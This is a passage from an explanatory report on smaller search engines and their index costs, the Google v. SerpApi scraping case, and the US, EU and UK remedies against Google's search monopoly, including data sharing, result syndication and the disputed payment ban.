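| Qwant | Mixed, partly own | Advertising | – |
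| Kagi | Mixed, mostly bought | Subscriptions | About 50,000 members in mid-2025 |
| Startpage | Bought from Google | Advertising | – |

Brave's search figure comes from the company itself (PPC Land, 2026). Google handles that many searches in a little over four hours. MPG ONE (2026) and WebFX (2026) compiled the shares for DuckDuckGo and Ecosia from Statcounter data. DuckDuckGo does better on computers. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2025 it was one of seven sites, out of 41 studied, that together received 95% of US desktop searches.

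None of these engines relies mainly on donations. Those that sell ads have small audiences and also face advertisers who, the US trial court found, divide their spending among search engines by market share. The US Department of Justice notes that Google, with 90% of queries, therefore gets roughly 90% of the money for text ads.

Kagi avoids advertising but has little capital. *Enough is enough—I dumped Google's worsening search for Kagi* lists about $3 million in funding from its founder and $2.55 million from users who bought shares. If 50,000 members each paid $10 a month, Kagi would take in $6 million a year.

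### What an index costs

DuckDuckGo's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, says that keeping a full index of the web generally costs more than $1 billion a year, which his company does not have. At that rate, all the money Kagi has raised would pay for about two days. Kagi estimates that Microsoft spent roughly $100 billion on Bing over 20 years. That figure presumably covers much more than the index, and Kagi has a reason to stress the cost because it wants courts to give smaller companies access to Google's index.

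Buying results is much cheaper at the volumes these engines handle. Brave charges $5 per 1,000 searches, so $1 billion would buy 200 billion searches a year, nearly seven times as many as people make on Brave's own engine. Google could spread the same $1 billion over about 5 trillion searches, which comes to about 0.02 cents per search.

A smaller index can still be useful. Brave's has 40 billion pages, and Brave adds or refreshes more than 100 million a day. At 100 million a day, going through the whole index once would take 400 days. Brave presumably revisits popular pages far more often, so its copies of obscure pages may be old. Brave also uses anonymous data from people who agree to share which pages they visit, which helps it find pages that people read.

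DuckDuckGo is building a full index too. In DuckDuckGo's *Duck Tales*, Weinberg and the company's technology chief, Caine Tighe, describe how it works. The crawler works much like Google's, but runs a page's code only if a simpler method does not retrieve the content. The software then extracts the title and main text and converts them into embeddings, lists of numbers that let a computer match texts by meaning. DuckDuckGo already uses the index for some searches. It tries one group of queries at a time and moves on to another if the results are poor.

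The index is mainly meant to supply DuckDuckGo's AI answers and chatbot. Tighe thinks AI systems are easier to serve than people, because they write queries without spelling mistakes, can read many results quickly and are less critical of them. This may let a company start with an index that would disappoint human users. Weinberg also hopes that AI will make an index much cheaper to run, but DuckDuckGo is still finding out by how much.

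### Microsoft's withdrawal and the market for results

Microsoft used to sell Bing results to other companies through an interface that their software could query. In February 2023 it announced price rises of up to tenfold for some customers. In May 2025 it said it would close the interface that August, and pointed customers to products for AI agents. DuckDuckGo was still using Bing's index in May 2026, so Microsoft evidently kept a separate arrangement with at least one large partner. Smaller companies had about three months to find another supplier.

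Google offers them little. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) and Kagi give these prices and restrictions:

| Source of results | Price per 1,000 searches | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | From $5 | None on who can buy |
| Google Custom Search | $5 | 10,000 searches a day, no new customers, closes January 1, 2027 |
| SerpApi | About $9–$25 | Copies Google's results without its permission |
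| Google's grounding service | $35 | Meant for AI answers |

Google also has an interface for searching the full web, but only for partners it has signed an agreement with.

The withdrawal left Brave with a large market. Brave says it supplies search results to most of the ten leading language models, and its advertising chief told MediaPost that Snowflake, Cohere and Mistral were major customers. Brave has variously reported billions of requests a week and several billion a month. Even one billion a month would bring in $60 million a year at the list price, though large customers may pay less. AI companies may therefore be paying for an index that Brave could not fund from its own searches alone.

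In November 2024, before Microsoft announced the closure, Ecosia and Qwant announced a joint company, European Search Perspective, to build an index and reduce their dependence on American suppliers. Tech.eu's *Ecosia partners with Qwant, launches own EU search alternative* (2025) reports that Ecosia users in France began receiving some results from the index in August 2025. According to Ecosia's *The internet just got better*, the company aimed to answer 30% of French queries this way by the end of that year and then expand to other countries. Even if it met that target, it would still have needed another supplier for the other 70%.

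### Google's case against SerpApi

Some companies that cannot buy Google's results get them from scrapers, which copy results pages automatically. SerpApi, which has about 42 employees, sends searches to Google that look as if they come from ordinary users and sells the results. Its customers include Nvidia and Perplexity. Kagi buys results from scrapers and says it will stop when Google or Microsoft offers a licence it can use.

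Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 under a US copyright law that forbids breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work. The lock is SearchGuard, which Google introduced in January 2025 to block automated searches. Google says SerpApi solves SearchGuard's test once and then shares the resulting pass with computers around the world. SerpApi answers that it provides only what anyone can see in a browser. It calculates that the minimum damages for the number of violations Google alleges would be $7.06 trillion, while its annual revenue is a few million dollars.

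Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims on July 20, 2026, but allowed Google to revise some of them, as PPC Land (2026) reports. She held that SearchGuard does not control access to copyrighted work when it protects ordinary search results. Google could still sue over content it licenses from others, such as images in its information panels, if the owners had authorised it to use SearchGuard. According to Search Engine Journal, Google had not given the terms of those licences.

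Google revised its complaint, citing its licence from Reddit among other things. The judge dismissed that version on November 9 and gave Google 21 days to file another. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) suggests that the case may be close to its end.

The rulings do not make scraping lawful. The judge accepted that disguising automated searches as human ones can count as bypassing an access control, and that Google has the right to sue. Google can also keep improving SearchGuard, so an engine that depends on a scraper could suddenly lose its results even if Google never wins in court. The lawsuit is awkward for Google too, because the stronger its claim that results pages are full of other people's copyrighted work, the more it helps publishers who object to AI Overviews.

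### Privacy and control over AI answers

A search engine can sell ads without keeping a record of its users. An advertiser can target the search "best herbicides for lawns" without knowing who typed it. Matthews (2015), in *DuckDuckGo*, quotes Weinberg as saying that the company was already profitable without tracking people.

A smaller search engine gives users more privacy if its company keeps its promises, but users mostly have to trust that it does. An engine that buys results from another company also has to send that company the query. 404 Media reports that Kagi removes identifying details from the requests it sends, but the words of a query can still reveal something about the user, for instance when people search for their own names. Privacy may also lower the quality of results, since Schaefer and Sapi found that clicks improved Yahoo's results more when Yahoo knew more about the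 people clicking.

DuckDuckGo also lets people choose whether to see AI answers, and has a version of its search page without them. Google users have to filter out AI Overviews one search at a time. The Next Web's *DuckDuckGo installs jumped 18% after Google killed the blue links* (2026) reports that after Google announced more AI features in May 2026, DuckDuckGo's US app installations rose an average of 18% week over week, and visits to its AI-free page rose 23%. According to CyberInsider, growth was much stronger in the US than elsewhere. DuckDuckGo takes this as a sign that people were reacting to Google, whose announcements mostly concerned the US.

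These are the company's own percentages for six days, and people who install an app may not keep using it. DuckDuckGo's share of US search visits was 1.84% in February and averaged 1.73% from January to September, so the surge does not seem to have produced a lasting increase. The Next Web puts the share at roughly 3% but gives no trend. DuckDuckGo is also showing more AI answers itself. In the third quarter of 2026, it extended them to more searches in French, Italian, German, Dutch and Spanish (DuckDuckGo, 2026). On DuckDuckGo too, people who want no AI answers have to use the AI-free page or change their settings.

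### Different sources and better results

An engine with its own index can find pages that Google leaves out and rank them by different rules. An engine that buys results may have less freedom. Kagi never accepted Microsoft's terms because they prohibited customers from reordering Bing's results or mixing them with others. DuckDuckGo, however, adds its own ranking to the results it gets from Bing.

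Users can easily get different sources by switching search tools, but the value of those sources is hard to judge. Grossman and colleagues found that even Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini share few sources. A different list helps only if it contains something useful that the first one missed. A second engine is probably most helpful for questions on which good sources disagree, and least helpful for finding a bank's login page.

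Blind tests are a better guide to quality than overlap. In the 2020 test, Cliqz, a small German engine, matched Google for popular queries but not for rare ones. The test covered only one engine at one time, but the result makes it plausible that a small engine can satisfy people for most everyday searches.

Evidence about the current engines is weaker. A 404 Media reporter who used Kagi for three months thought it felt like Google in better days, but called this a nonscientific impression. Kagi's results also include Google's, so some of the credit belongs to Google. Brave tested AI answers on 1,500 queries and ranked its own system second and Perplexity last. PPC Land notes that Brave did not explain in detail how it chose the queries, or say whether it had used the same ones in an earlier round. The test also measured written answers, so it provides little evidence about the quality of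 Brave's ordinary links.

### Independence from foreign suppliers

Shortly after Donald Trump won a second term, Ecosia's chief executive, Christian Kroll, told DW (2024) that Europeans needed to make sure "that nobody can blackmail us". Kroll hopes to handle 10% of Europe's search traffic by 2030. In March 2026 the joint company, European Search Perspective, wrote to all 27 EU heads of government and offered to build national indexes. Its *European Initiative Offers to Establish Sovereign National Search Indices Across the EU* (2026) says American and Russian companies answer 99.5% of European queries, and predicts economic collapse within days if foreign indexes became unavailable.

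The company was seeking government support, and its prediction is extreme. But Microsoft's closure of its interface shows that a supplier can withdraw for ordinary commercial reasons, with little notice. A second index is useful in such a case only if it already exists, because building one takes years. An individual gains little from switching early, since anyone can change engines in a minute if Google fails. But regular users benefit the public by giving a second index the income and data it needs to be ready.

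That reasoning applies only to engines with an index. If Google stopped supplying Startpage, its users would lose their results along with Google's.

### Where Google is still ahead

Rare and local searches are the most likely to disappoint people who leave Google. A small engine has less click data to improve its results and older copies of obscure pages, and it may not have the user's location. Kagi's *Waiting for dawn in search* describes a new setting for entering a location by hand, one of a series of weekly improvements to local results. Weinberg writes in *Some surprising things about DuckDuckGo you probably don't know* that DuckDuckGo has had its own index of local businesses for more than ten years. But he doesn't expect the company ever to produce all its own map data or sports statistics, so it will have to keep buying them.

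Most people also say they prefer Google. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that about 95% of people picked it on Europe's Android choice screens. According to PPC Land, a University of Antwerp analysis of the Digital Markets Act found that the law's choice screens had mainly helped Mozilla and Microsoft rather than European challengers.

These choices are good evidence of what people want before they have tried anything else, but weaker evidence of whether they would be satisfied after switching. Many of the people Allcott and colleagues paid to use Bing decided to keep it. However, Bing is much larger than any engine in the table and has far more data, so the finding may not apply to them equally. It may apply better to DuckDuckGo than to Mojeek, because DuckDuckGo shows many of the same links as Bing.

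### What one person's switch changes

People who switch search engines can change what Google records about them and how often they see AI answers, even if nobody else switches. They can't do much for publishers, because Google will still show AI Overviews to its other users.

Switching to a smaller search engine has little effect on Google. With the invented incomes used earlier, a person who makes 1,000 searches a year brings in $50 for Google or $25 for a smaller engine. If a million such people switched, Google would lose $50 million a year, about 0.02% of its current annual search revenue. Google's 2020 study suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing revenue, so a loss of that size is unlikely to make it improve them.

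The same million people would bring a smaller engine $25 million, a fortieth of Weinberg's estimate for a full index. They would also supply data, which help a small engine more than a large one. Where the money goes depends on who supplies the results. Startpage users still see Google's ads, and DuckDuckGo's growth also helps Microsoft. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, expects that most competitors will never build their own index but could compete by combining results from several suppliers. One of Google's competitors helped fund the article's research. If Sharma is right, people who use Brave and Mojeek also help other small engines by keeping those two suppliers in business.

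People can use more than one search engine, such as Brave for most searches and Google to check a shop's opening hours. Brave's search engine works in any browser. The company says that Chrome added it to its worldwide list of search engines in July 2026, which makes it easier to set as the default, but people still have to look for it in the settings.

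## What courts and regulators have ordered, and what the evidence predicts

Smaller search engines have few users, little click data and too little income to pay for a full index. Judge Amit Mehta's *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) ordered Google to loosen its default contracts and supply rivals with some of what they lack. It took effect on February 3, 2026, and lasts six years unless the court extends it or ends it early.

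Mehta applied the rule from the earlier Microsoft case that a more drastic remedy requires stronger evidence that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. He found that Google's contracts had contributed significantly to its monopolies but were not the only cause, and he refused to make Google sell Chrome. He also refused a payment ban, mandatory choice screens, an opt-out for publishers and a rule against Google favouring its own services.

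Judge Mehta wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case". It had hardly come up at the 2023 trial. By the 2025 remedies hearing, witnesses described chatbots as a possible threat to Google, and an Apple executive testified that AI companies might threaten Google more in the coming years than existing search engines did. Mehta did not want Google to protect its Gemini app with the kind of contracts that had protected its search engine, so he applied the contract rules to both. Google had itself suggested some limits for AI products, but Mehta rejected its version as "relaxed", according to May (2025), in *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google*.

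### Looser contracts

Google may still pay to be the default, but each contract is limited to one year. It can no longer require phone makers to take its search app, Chrome or Gemini to get the Play Store. It also can't pay phone makers or carriers to leave out a rival's search engine, browser or AI product. Nor can it make payment for one of its products depend on placement of another, so a phone maker that accepts money for placing Chrome can still refuse the search app.

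Similar rules let Apple and other browser makers choose a different default for private browsing or for some devices, and bar Google from withholding its payments for the rest. This removes the condition that made small deals with rivals expensive. If Apple gave Bing a tenth of Safari's searches, Apple would now lose only Google's payments on those searches, about $2 billion a year.

Microsoft still might not be able to match that, because Apple had expected to earn less from Bing than from Google even if it received all of Bing's advertising revenue. The new freedom is more useful to an engine that Apple wants for reasons other than money, possibly DuckDuckGo in Safari's private browsing mode.

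Europe's experience also suggests that these rules will shift few searches away from Google by themselves. Market shares hardly changed after the EU loosened Google's Android contracts in 2018 but let it keep paying phone makers. Google lost far more market share in Turkey, where the regulator also restricted payments. The US rules go further than the EU's did because they limit the length of contracts and forbid package deals, but they still let Google, the richest bidder, bid for default placement.

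Distributors such as Mozilla and Samsung keep their income and gain some bargaining power, but a one-year contract makes the next year's income less certain. Users will notice little unless a distributor changes a default. The rules do not affect Chrome's default because Google sets it without a contract.

AI companies may benefit more than search engines. A phone maker can now install Perplexity's app beside Gemini without losing money from Google. That matters most for little-known AI companies, because ChatGPT reached more than a billion weekly users without such deals. One-year contracts also suit a fast-growing company, which can bid again each year instead of waiting out a five-year agreement like the one Apple signed in 2021.

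### What Google has to share

Google must give qualified competitors two sets of data at marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of providing them. The first covers every page in its search index. Google must supply each page's address, the times it first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score and a note of any duplicates, but it does not have to supply the page's contents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a competitor gets this list once and then has to crawl the pages itself.

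Such a list could save a new crawler a lot of wasted work, because the spam scores show which pages to skip. It does little to reduce the cost of running an index. It will also go out of date, and small engines have the most trouble keeping obscure pages current.

The second set is the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed, two systems that help Google rank results. Google has to share these data at least twice, and the court will decide whether to require more. Google does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or trained language models. Competitors may use the data only to run a search engine, search text ads or an AI product, and may not pass them on without permission.

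The best available prediction is that the court-ordered sharing of click data will hardly change Google's market share. When Allcott and colleagues simulated Google sharing all its click data, its market share stayed the same. The court's remedy is weaker because Google has to deliver data only a few times, which won't show rivals what people are currently clicking on. But Bing was the only rival in the simulation, and smaller search engines have more to gain from the same data.

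How much of that gain remains depends on privacy rules that the plaintiffs set with advice from a technical committee. A rare query can identify the person who typed it, for example if it contains a name and a street. The simplest protection is to delete queries that only a few people have made, but that would leave mostly popular queries, on which Cliqz already matched Google. Strong privacy rules could therefore remove the records that small engines need most. Mehta seems to have anticipated this, since any limit on the number of deliveries must account for how useful the data remain after the privacy measures.

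### Buying Google's results

A qualified competitor can also get a five-year syndication licence, under which Google supplies results for the competitor to show under its own name. The licence covers ordinary links, spelling corrections, maps, images, videos and information panels, but not AI Overviews. Google must offer financial terms at least as good as those it gives any other syndication customer, and it may use the competitor's queries for its own products only as far as its most restrictive existing agreement allows.

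In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its US queries. The limit then falls, on a schedule the court will set, to push companies into building their own index. Competitors choose which queries to send, so an engine that received 100 queries could answer 60 common ones itself and buy results for the 40 it handled worst. That may be enough at first, since 38.7% of Bing's searches were for rare queries. Syndication could therefore fix much of a small engine's worst weakness, but only while the limit stays high.

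People who already use small search engines would get better results. A smaller number would switch from Google, because better results do little for people who never try another engine. Startpage already shows Google's results unchanged and has remained small.

Sharma expects syndication to help competition in the short term and the shared data to help within the six years, as companies use it to build their own systems. This sequence makes sense for an engine that has users but a small index, but less so for a company like Startpage, which would have to replace most of its results to use the new licence. Such a company can keep its existing agreement instead.

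AI companies face another limit, because Google has to answer only queries from human users in the United States, not "synthetic queries", a term the judgment does not define. If the term covers the extra searches that AI systems run through query fan-out, an AI company could buy results for a user's original words but not for those extra searches. The licence would then be much less useful to OpenAI than to DuckDuckGo. A competitor also can't use Google's results to serve another company's customers, so Brave could not resell them through the interface it runs for AI developers.

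### Buying Google's ads

The order on text ads may do more to change who can afford to pay for a default. Google must let qualified competitors show its text ads for five years, on any share of their queries. In the invented herbicide auction, 1,000 searches earned $250 on the large engine and $125 on the small one. If the small engine showed Google's ads and Google kept 30% of the $250, the small engine would make $175.

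This increase understates the effect on bidding for defaults. In the earlier bidding example, the default brought either company 300 million extra queries, worth $15 million to Google (5 cents each) and $7.5 million to the rival (2.5 cents each). If the rival showed Google's ads and Google kept the same 30%, the rival would earn 3.5 cents per query. Google would earn the other 1.5 cents on each query it lost, so winning the default would add only 3.5 cents per query for Google too. Each company could therefore bid up to $10.5 million. Their maximum bids would be equal under any split, because whatever Google keeps from the rival's searches reduces both companies' gain from winning by the same amount.

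Real bids would not be equal. The order leaves out product listing ads, which earn Google money on shopping queries. An engine that shares little user data with Google may also get less valuable ads, and the example assumes that people click on ads equally often on both engines. Google may also use what it learns from these ads to improve its own advertising systems, which would preserve part of its data advantage. Still, the calculation suggests that ad syndication addresses Google's financial advantage more directly than the other orders do.

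Google must also report certain changes in its ad auction to the technical committee and the plaintiffs, and either publish them or explain why it need not. The order does not stop Google from raising prices, but advertisers might learn why a price rose when nobody had changed a bid.

### Who qualifies, and when

To qualify, a company has to meet data security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to US national security, and show a plan to invest and compete in search or search text ads. It must reapply every year. Companies of any size can apply, including one as large as OpenAI or Microsoft.

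The technical committee has five members with expertise in fields such as search software, economics and privacy. Google pays for it but does not control it. The committee can inspect Google's source code and interview its employees. It also advises the plaintiffs on who should qualify.

Setting it up took much of 2026. The court appointed the first three members in January, but contract negotiations kept them from starting work until the end of March, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). In that May report, the plaintiffs expected competitors to get data and syndicated results in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. User data could take longer because Google has up to six months to build the privacy protections after the plaintiffs choose them. Even if they had chosen them on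 the day of the report, Google would have had until November.

By mid-August the two sides were still working out whether committee staff could be made to testify and where they could work afterwards. For the limits on later employment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) lists eleven companies as competitors of Google, including Anthropic, Brave, DuckDuckGo, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity, but it does not identify any company that has qualified.

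In October, Google complained to the district court that the enforcers were demanding unreasonable measures beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The contract rules, by contrast, have applied since February, when Google told the plaintiffs that it had done everything needed to comply. The plaintiffs have obtained one recent contract to check this.

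Delay favours Google because the judgment expires in February 2032. A five-year licence signed in early 2027 would end at about the same time. Mehta allowed for a year of preparation and expected the data orders to take years to affect competition. According to Law360, he wondered aloud in April whether changing technology would require further changes to the order.

### The dispute over a payment ban

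Mehta agreed that a payment ban could help restore competition, because browser and phone makers would have to look to other search engines for a share of revenue. He also accepted that, without a ban, they would tend to stay with Google because it can pay more. He refused to impose one mainly because Apple, Mozilla and phone makers could lose income, and their customers might then face higher prices or worse products. He was not certain this would happen, but thought the risk was enough to justify refusing the ban.

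He also cited a study that found a payment ban would greatly reduce Google's market share but leave users worse off, since most prefer Google. The description fits a simulation by Allcott and colleagues in which Bing became the default in every browser. It probably overstates what a payment ban would do on computers, because Google could still be the default in Chrome.

The U.S. Department of Justice argues that Mehta should have decided whether his order would restore competition without a payment ban before he considered Mozilla's finances or the price of phones. It relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont, under which a court in a government antitrust case must first find a remedy that restores competition. The court can choose the remedy that does least harm to others only when several would work.

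The department also says he did not address part of the problem. He had found that Google's payments, besides making Google the default, discouraged Apple from starting a search engine. Shorter contracts do not remove that deterrent, because the payments have amounted to 17.5% of Apple's operating profit and starting a rival search engine would put them at risk.

The state enforcers add that Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. This is a strong argument about Google's profits, but it doesn't show what distributors would do if Google could not pay them.

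That decision matters more than anything else for market share. Safari and Firefox account for about 28% of US queries. In the experiment, people who had switched to Bing for $10 still made 46% of their searches there two months later. If Apple and Mozilla switched to Bing and their users behaved the same way, about 13% of all US queries would move to Bing. If both companies kept Google without being paid, no queries would move, and Google would save the money. The 13% estimate may be too high, because everyone in that group had agreed to try Bing. It also applies results from computers to Safari, which people use mostly on phones.

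Apple could easily afford to keep Google as its default without payment, though it would lose a lot of money either way. Mozilla has less choice, since it reportedly gets most of its revenue from Google and would need another company to pay. A ban on payments that covered Apple but exempted small browsers would avoid much of that harm, and it would fit Hovenkamp's view that the danger comes from one dominant company holding nearly all the defaults. The department accepts that a court could weigh a partial ban against a complete one, but only if both would restore competition.

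The department's argument that users will benefit rests on gains that nobody has measured. The department fairly criticizes the study Mehta cited for not estimating the long-run gains from competition, but the lack of an estimate is not evidence that those gains are large.

Mehta found continued payments easier to accept because AI companies had more money to compete for distribution than traditional search engines did. The Justice Department replies that AI companies may lose their chance to challenge Google while it keeps buying defaults. ChatGPT's growth outside the browser's address bar partly supports Mehta's reasoning. But being the default also lets Google show people its own AI answers, so they have less reason to open another app.

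Mehta has said he might reconsider a payment ban if the other remedies fail. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, notes that nobody knows when he might do so or how the remedies would first have to fail. Google says the court could reconsider a ban only if circumstances changed. The Justice Department disagrees, and Mehta left the question open.

### The appeal and the economists' briefs

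Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole verdict. It argues, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google wins on that point, the remedies will be overturned along with the verdict.

Google objects to sharing data and results even if the verdict stands. It says the court should have worked out how much rivals would have gained without the illegal contracts, and restored no more than that. The department answers that nobody can reconstruct more than ten years of lost competition, and that Google's own expert accepted this. It also says the appeals court rejected such a test in the Microsoft case.

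Under Google's position, a company could escape a remedy by breaking the law for so long that the damage became impossible to measure. But Google reasonably objects that these orders also give rivals access to advantages it earned lawfully, since it was already the largest search engine before much of the conduct at issue.

Google also objects to including AI companies, because they were not part of the markets in which the court found a monopoly. The department notes that Google proposed applying the contract rules to AI products, but that does not settle whether AI companies should receive Google's data. The better argument for including them is that chatbots now answer many of the questions people used to type into a search box, so a remedy limited to traditional search engines could miss the rivals most likely to take users from Google.

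Several groups of economists have filed briefs. Allcott and Gentzkow, two of the researchers behind the main field experiment, filed one together. Twelve economics and business professors, including Nancy Rose and Aviv Nevo, signed another. Fiona Scott Morton and Gene Kimmelman joined a brief by economists, legal scholars and technology scholars, and Luis Cabral and David Teece joined a separate one with legal scholars. The government's list of these briefs does not show which side each supports.

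Both sides can cite the published work of Allcott and colleagues. Most people in their experiment preferred Google even after trying Bing, but the researchers have also recommended combining a payment ban with a delayed choice screen.

DuckDuckGo (2026) also filed a brief, arguing from its own research that Google's defaults distort what people choose. It has a clear commercial interest in that conclusion, and its earlier tests predicted that choice menus would have a much larger effect than they later had in Europe.

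Google and the department jointly asked the court to hear oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set an argument date by October 21, when the department filed its final brief.

### Duties in the EU and Britain

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to give other search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising personal data. Unlike the US judgment, the law does not require Google to supply finished results or ads. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify which data Google has to share, how it should anonymise them, and whether chatbot companies are entitled to them.

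These questions, like the privacy rules in the United States, matter because a data set without rare queries does little to help a small search engine. Vasquez Duque estimates that the Digital Markets Act as a whole has taken little search share from Google in the EU, so data sharing has probably moved few users so far. A fuller data set could move more users, although the simulation gives little reason to expect a large shift from Google to Bing.

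The same law forbids Google to rank its own services above similar ones from other companies. In March 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Google had broken this rule by favoring its own shopping, hotel and other services in search results. Mehta refused to impose such a rule in the US case.

Britain's designation of Google in general search covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app. In January 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority proposed a rule that would require Google to rank results fairly and give businesses an effective way to complain.

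Ranking rules mainly help companies such as Booking.com and Yelp, which compete with Google's own services for clicks on its results page. The rules give users no reason to leave Google and could make its results more useful, so they are unlikely to reduce its share of general search. They also become harder to enforce as AI answers spread. A regulator can check whether Google's hotel service appears above a competitor's in a list of links, but it will find it harder to tell whether an AI Overview treated a website fairly, because Overviews often cite sites that are not on the first page of ordinary results.
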